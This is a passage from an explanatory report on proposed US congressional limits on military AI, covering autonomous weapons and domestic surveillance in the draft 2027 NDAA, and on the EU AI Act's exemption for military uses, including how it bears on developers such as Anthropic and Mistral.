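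Accounts of the surveillance provision also differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang judged it less specific than the other Democratic proposals. Both may be right, since a broad ban can lack the definitions that would make it hard to evade.

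The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update its directive, considering many of the same issues. It also addresses one matter that no known supplier contract restricts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, members of the House committee wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

Even the Senate's rules would depend on enforcement. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

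### Prospects from January 2027

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was unfinished in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only got through committee in the Senate. In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cited the act by its Senate bill number. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends on 3 January, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

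Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so the party that sponsored most of these proposals will control the committees. That makes stricter wording more likely in the act for fiscal 2028, if not before. The committees' Democratic majorities could also issue subpoenas to pursue Warren's questions. Republicans have shown some willingness to restrain the Pentagon too. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interpreted both chambers' bills, written under Republican majorities, as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

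The President could veto stricter limits, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence authorisation act on 1 January 2021, but that dispute was over other provisions. The more likely outcome is a compromise that requires human judgment and record-keeping by law but lets the Pentagon define the terms.

### The European Union

European developers cannot rely on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to set limits on military AI, because it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The exemption exists largely because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If a model is also sold to the public, the Act still covers its civilian uses.

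Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European developer that refused a military use "would be relying on its contract, not on regulation". If the French armed forces wanted to use Mistral's models for something the company opposed, Mistral would have to rely on whatever limits it had negotiated in its framework agreement. Anthropic was in roughly the same position before February 2026.

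Constantin went a little too far in adding that there would be no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. EU procurement rules let a defence ministry exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable for national security, and the bidder can contest the decision in a national court.

Europeans also have some protection against surveillance that does not depend on suppliers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, and the court's judgments bind every EU member state. The EU has no binding rule on autonomous weapons comparable to the Senate's draft. If that draft became law, it would apply to the American military whichever developer's model the military used, even if that developer had asked for no limits.
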